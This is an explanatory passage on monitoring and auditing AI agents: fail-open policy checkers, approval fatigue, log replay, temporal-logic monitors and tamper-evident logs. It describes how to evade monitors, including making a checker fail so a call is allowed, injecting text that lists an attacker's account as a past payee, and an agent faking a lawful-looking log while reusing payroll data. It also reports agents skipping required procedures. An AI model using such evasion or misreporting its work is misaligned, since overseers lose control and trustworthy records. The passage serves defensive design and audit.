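*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model and act on its reply. The paper refers to the constraints on each call as that call's contract. AI agents read a description of each call's job, without seeing the code, and worked out which constraints the call needed. Human reviewers then checked the results.

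The programs enforced 78% of their existing constraints in code. But 67% of the constraints in prompts were only requests to the model, and the researchers found 268 that code could easily have checked. Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after, only 5.3% met every constraint they needed. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format but not, for example, that the model had been offered the tool it named.

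63% of the necessary constraints were missing or incomplete. Many of these constraints concern reliability, so this figure is not the share of access rules that fail. The researchers linked only 7% of the gaps to a possible attack or harmful model error. These gaps came from 60 underlying weaknesses, 38 of which caused harm in tests. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, which is strong evidence for moving rules from prompts into code.

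Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy checker that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call. In another system, Skyvern, the policy code correctly refused a click, but the code that performed the click never read the refusal.

Companies therefore have to test the whole path from rule to action, and check that their tests catch errors. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, moved a rule-based gate from Windows to Linux, where it decided all 61 test cases correctly. Jing then made 50 deliberate changes to the gate, one at a time, and for four of them all the tests still passed. One of these four removed a command for switching user accounts from the list of privileged tools. The accounting firm could check its own tests by deleting the condition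 that a payment's approver must differ from its drafter. If every test still passes, the firm needs to add one that covers this condition.

### False denials and approval requests

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly refuses each legitimate call with probability $q$, and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one false denial in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

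If a policy wrongly refused 1% of calls, 18% of 20-call tasks would include at least one wrongful refusal. Many systems try to avoid this by asking a person about doubtful calls instead of refusing them.

People approve many requests that they should refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one case, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, but it copied raw invoice rows into that report several steps earlier.

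| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, though reviewers took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two displays may be due to chance. At work, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, so reviewers would probably be less alert.

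In Yan's study, setting rules in advance reduced the number of approval requests but weakened protection. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked.

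Outside lab studies, many people stop reviewing agents' requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A monitor that learned permissions from past approvals could therefore base its policy on approvals that users gave without careful review.

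*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval less often by grouping related actions into one request, asking about a whole plan, or asking only when an action would leave a sandbox. The designs in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) averaged 0.75 requests per ordinary AgentDojo task and completed all 97 tasks. However, the researchers simulated the approvers and assumed the effects of fatigue instead of measuring them.

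At that rate, an accounting firm whose assistants handled 200 tasks a day would get 150 requests. If each took 33 seconds, someone would spend about 80 minutes a day on them. Asking only about the risky payments that need a human reviewer anyway would cut this time.

### Emergency overrides

Sometimes following a rule does more harm than breaking it. Suppose Miller's flour supplier will stop deliveries unless it gets paid today, Ana has drafted the payment, and nobody else can approve it. An emergency override would let Ana release the payment herself. The rule then becomes

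$$\mathrm{release}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{approved}(p) \;\vee\; \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{override}(p),$$

where "approved" means approved by someone other than the drafter. The firm can no longer guarantee that two people handled every payment, only that two people did or that someone used the override. The remaining guarantee depends on who can create an override event. A person should have to do this through a separate login that the assistant can't use. Like an ordinary approval, the override should cover one exact payment and expire quickly, because an attacker could exploit one that covered the whole day's payments. The monitor should also notify Carla immediately.

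An override must not erase history. If Ana bypasses the Chinese Wall to read Southbank's forecasts, she knows about both banks, however good her reason, so the monitor has to record the read and apply later rules accordingly. The firm could reasonably allow overrides for urgent payments, which a bank may be able to recall, but not for competitors' files, because Ana can't unlearn what she has read. It could give Southbank's urgent work to Ben instead.

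A checker that allows calls when it fails creates an unintended override, which an attacker can trigger by making the checker fail, without involving a person. Refusing calls instead preserves the rule but stops all the affected work during an outage, which is when staff most need a deliberate override. If staff need the same override every week, the firm should rewrite the rule.

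## What an auditor can establish from the record

When Ana overrides a rule to pay Miller's supplier, the firm stops trying to prevent a wrongful payment and relies on an auditor to catch one later. An auditor may want to know whether the monitor applied its policy, whether the agent's actions satisfied that policy, or whether the data was used for the declared purpose. The answers can differ. If Southbank's conflict class is missing, the monitor can apply its policy correctly to the facts it has and still allow a read that breaks the Chinese Wall. Every tool call may also satisfy the rules even though Miller's payroll data is eventually used for marketing.

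| Audit question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Did the monitor apply its policy? | Every request, including refused ones, with the decision, the reason, the policy version, and the labels and history the monitor used |
| Did the agent's actions satisfy the policy? | Every action that ran, with its arguments, result and time, the user who delegated the task, and approvals tied to exact actions |
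| Did the use of the data serve the declared purpose? | The purpose label and its source, the task each action belonged to, and which data influenced which outputs |

### What each entry is for

To check the monitor, an auditor reruns each recorded request under the policy in force at the time and compares the decisions. Without the policy version, a £9,400 payment that was within the limit in March could look like a violation if the firm lowered the limit below that amount in April. The log should include refused calls because they can reveal false denials or an agent that tried several ways around a rule. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a robot monitor that logs accepted and rejected actions with a reason code and the mission version. If a language model made part of the decision, it may answer differently on a rerun, so the log should keep its original answer.

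To check what the agent did, the auditor needs the results of its tool calls as well as the requests. A request to pay a supplier doesn't show that the money left the account, and a search request doesn't show whose files the search returned. The auditor also needs to know whose authority the agent was using. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway where users sign every message with a secret key, and each tool call must carry the identifier of the latest signed message. The log can then link a payment to a particular user's signed message, not just to the assistant's credentials.

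The record should show where each purpose label came from, because a label from the operator's table is much better evidence than one the agent wrote itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends recording which inputs each action drew on and what the agent drops when it shortens its context. In the paper's example, a long web page triggers this shortening, which removes one of the user's constraints. Text from the page then enters the agent's saved memory, and a later session acts on it. An auditor who had only the later session's tool calls couldn't explain why the agent took a forbidden action.

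### Replaying the log against a process

*Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) tests a purpose label by comparing the log with the process an organisation uses to achieve that purpose. Its example is a hospital, where there are too many accesses to check by hand. One group of hospitals cited in the paper opened more than 20,000 patient records a day. The hospital draws a diagram of each process, such as treatment or a clinical trial. Each log entry gives the user, role, action, object, task, case, time, and whether the task succeeded. A case is one run of a process, such as one patient's treatment.

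An algorithm replays the entries of each case in order and keeps track of every stage the case could have reached. An entry fits if it belongs to a task already under way or starts a task that can come next. If $S_i$ is the set of possible stages after entry $e_i$, then

$$S_i = \{\, s' : s \xrightarrow{\,e_i\,} s' \text{ for some } s \in S_{i-1} \,\},$$

and the algorithm reports an infringement as soon as $S_i$ is empty. It has to track several stages because the log doesn't record every choice. When a cardiologist orders a scan, for instance, the log doesn't show whether lab tests will follow. Petković and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and accepts a case exactly when the process could have produced it, provided every loop in the process contains a step that the log records.

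In one example, a patient called Jane has not agreed to the use of her data for research. Bob, a cardiologist, needs patients for a clinical trial, so he opens many records and gives treatment as his purpose. Jane's real treatment produces 16 entries, from her first visit to a general practitioner to her discharge, and all of them fit the treatment process. Bob's search creates a new case with only one entry, a cardiologist reading her record. Treatment has to start with a general practitioner, so the algorithm reports an infringement.

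The accounting firm could define tax work as a five-step process: the client requests a return, the assistant reads the payroll file, the assistant drafts the return, an accountant checks it, and the assistant sends it.

| Recorded steps in one case | Result of replay |
|---|---|
| Request, payroll read, draft, check, return sent | Fits |
| Payroll read | Fails at the first step |
| Request, payroll read, email to an insurer | Fails at the email |
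| Request, payroll read | Fits so far |

The algorithm accepts unfinished cases, so the firm should set a time limit after which it investigates them. The algorithm also allows any action while a suitable task is under way, which is why Petković and colleagues keep an ordinary access check on every request.

### Imitating a lawful process

Someone who knows the process can imitate it, which Petković and colleagues call a mimicry attack. They think this is hard in a hospital because treatment involves several people with different roles, so Bob would need accomplices. He could also file his search under Jane's real case, but this works only while a cardiologist is supposed to be reading her record. The hospital could shorten that period by requiring people to finish one task before starting another.

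An AI agent may be able to complete every step of a process without accomplices. If one assistant can open a tax case, read the payroll file, and draft and check the return, it can produce a perfect log for a return that nobody requested. The firm should therefore make some steps depend on people the assistant doesn't control. The request should come from Miller's, and Ana should check the draft.

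The simplest imitation requires no false entries. The assistant prepares a return that Miller's needs, then reuses the salaries in a pension offer. It files the offer under a marketing case, where the process is to look up a contact and send an email. Both cases fit their processes. To connect the email with the payroll file, the auditor needs a record of what was in the model's context when it wrote the offer. Even that record shows only that the salaries could have influenced the offer.

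A successful replay therefore doesn't prove the purpose, and neither does a log that passes a planning audit. A failed replay isn't conclusive either. Petković and colleagues point out that physicians depart from procedures in emergencies, and that some steps, such as discussing a patient by telephone, never reach the log.

### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Agents often depart from procedures without any emergency. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven open-weight models on 12 kinds of procedure that required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the tasks needed no outside knowledge. For each task, the researchers wrote rules about which tools to call, with which arguments, how often and in what order. If rule $i$ has weight $w_i$ and $V$ is the set of rules that a run broke, its compliance score is

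$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

These are the results for four of the models, without any enforcement:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Checks on overall order passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 0.91 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 0.83 | 45% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 0.87 | 69% |

All seven models were weakest at following the required order. Elkoussy and Perez think that models take shortcuts when following the procedure is tedious, for example by making several calls at once instead of one at a time. An auditor who replayed these runs would flag many of them, although no agent had misused any data.

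A firm that relies on replay should therefore enforce the order of important steps as the agent works. When the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, compliance improved for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0.79 to 0.96, while two models that already scored well did slightly worse. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, made three models less compliant than they were without enforcement. Training a small model with the compliance score as a reward also raised its score on unfamiliar procedures from 0.63 to 0.80. Results may differ for procedures with real tools and unclear instructions.

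In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find functions and classes in public code repositories. They checked whether every name, path and number in the answer appeared in a tool result. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed this check. Those answers probably came from its training data. An auditor therefore can't assume that the recorded reads include all the information an agent used.

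### Checking recorded attacks with temporal logic

A history rule can work without a model of the whole process. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls. Each rule required an earlier approval for one type of action: deleting something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

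| Recorded runs | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged a call before the final harmful one, which would have left time to intervene. But the rules also flagged 79% of ordinary banking runs, far too many for a monitor that blocks calls. The researchers recommend using them only to select runs for a person to review.

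The results are weak evidence that temporal logic itself is useful, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. A rule that requires an approval therefore flags every payment it recognises, and a simple search for words such as "transfer" in tool names would do the same.

A rule that used more of the history worked better. It flagged a payment only if the payee's account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, it reduced false alarms in GPT-4o's banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 ordinary runs from many models, it removed 75 false alarms.

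The researchers attacked the monitor by adding a line to the recorded text that listed the attacker's account as a past payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting an account only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. The new rule stopped every evasion they tested without changing detection or false alarms. On logs without this attack, it gave the same results as the old rule, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. An auditor can also make the mistake of trusting recorded text, because a log may accurately record false text.

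None of the recorded runs had real timestamps or showed the state of the system before and after each action. Only 1.2% of the STAC attacks contained an explicit approval. AgentDojo gives the user just one message per run, so nobody can approve an action after the agent proposes it, and a better log format alone wouldn't change that. In τ-bench, where customers talk to the agent throughout, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

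One proposed record has twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and the trust domain, which indicates whether the source is trustworthy. These fields would support most history rules. A purpose audit would also need the purpose label and its source, and a check on the monitor would need the monitor's decisions and the policy version.

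### Missing and conflicting entries

A gap in the log can make a lawful action look like a violation, as when Carla's approval of a payment is missing, or hide a real violation, as when an email that leaked data is missing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) therefore treats each fact as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a shorter policy containing only what remains to be checked.

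Suppose the accounting firm may send payroll data to recipient $r$ only if

$$\mathrm{client}(r) \;\vee\; \mathrm{taxoffice}(r) \;\vee\; \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{consent}(r),$$

where the last condition means that the client agreed earlier to this recipient. The log shows that $r$ was an insurer, but the consent records haven't arrived. The first two conditions are false, so the policy shrinks to $\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{consent}(r)$, and the auditor knows which record to look for. Garg and colleagues prove that a more complete log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the shorter one. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, likewise distinguish strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on events that the log may have missed.

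Some facts require a person's judgement, however complete the log is. For example, HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, lets a hospital give information to the police if it believes a death was suspicious. Garg and colleagues estimated that software could fully check 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. They also left people to decide whether one purpose is a special case of another. In Byun and colleagues' approach, a person settles this in advance by building a purpose tree.

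Records can also conflict. The monitor may log a successful payment that doesn't appear on the bank statement. The firm should decide beforehand which record to rely on for each fact, such as the bank's ledger for whether money moved, and treat the fact as unknown if that record is unavailable.

An auditor should not treat the agent's own account as proof of what it did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that signs a receipt for each tool call and compares the receipts with the agent's report. The software can detect a call that the agent invented or left out, or a claim that a search returned five results when it returned three.

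Receipts and monitors miss any action that bypasses them. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent systems switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so an auditor would have found nothing wrong in the gateway's log.

### Protecting the log and deleting from it

An attacker who can edit the log can hide a theft. The usual protection is a hash chain, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

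$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

If someone changes the amount of an old payment, the stored fingerprints no longer match, and a program that recomputes the chain can find the first mismatch. But someone who controls the whole log can replace it with a new chain. AuthGuard-R therefore signs the latest fingerprint at regular intervals or stores it with a separate trusted service. An attacker could still rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint was signed or stored, so the accounting firm might do this after every payment.

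A detailed log is also a privacy risk. If it keeps every tool result, it will contain Miller's salaries, perhaps long after the tax return is finished. An auditor who reads the full logs for Northbank and Southbank will have information about both banks. The GDPR limits how much personal data an organisation may hold and for how long, and these limits apply to logs too. AuthGuard-R recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role, and keeping only the evidence an investigation needs.

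The firm could log each file's identifier, version and label instead of its contents. An auditor could then check compliance with a Chinese Wall, but not whether an email labelled "tax work" was really an advertisement. Replacing a salary with a plain fingerprint is unsafe because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all plausible salaries and look for a match.

Kodathala's gateway allows the firm to erase personal data without breaking the hash chain. It encrypts the contents of log entries, and when someone is entitled to erasure, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the rows. An auditor can still confirm that the entries existed and in what order, but can no longer read their contents. Auditors should therefore do routine purpose audits soon after the work, before the firm has to delete the evidence.

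### What the law requires

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the accounting firm, not its clients, has to answer for a missing record. An auditor can't determine from a log whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, so the firm should keep its written assessment of compatibility with its logs.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act's term "intended purpose" means the use for which the provider designed the whole system, not the purposes attached to a piece of data.

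Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention refused calls, policy versions or the purpose of each access. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures involve unclear roles, delegation or oversight. For example, a log may show that Carla approved a payment but not whether she saw that the account number had changed.

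According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

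An assistant that only drafts tax returns and supplier payments probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. The legal minimum retention period is also too short for a Chinese Wall policy, which requires a lasting record of whose files Ana has read, though not copies of the files.
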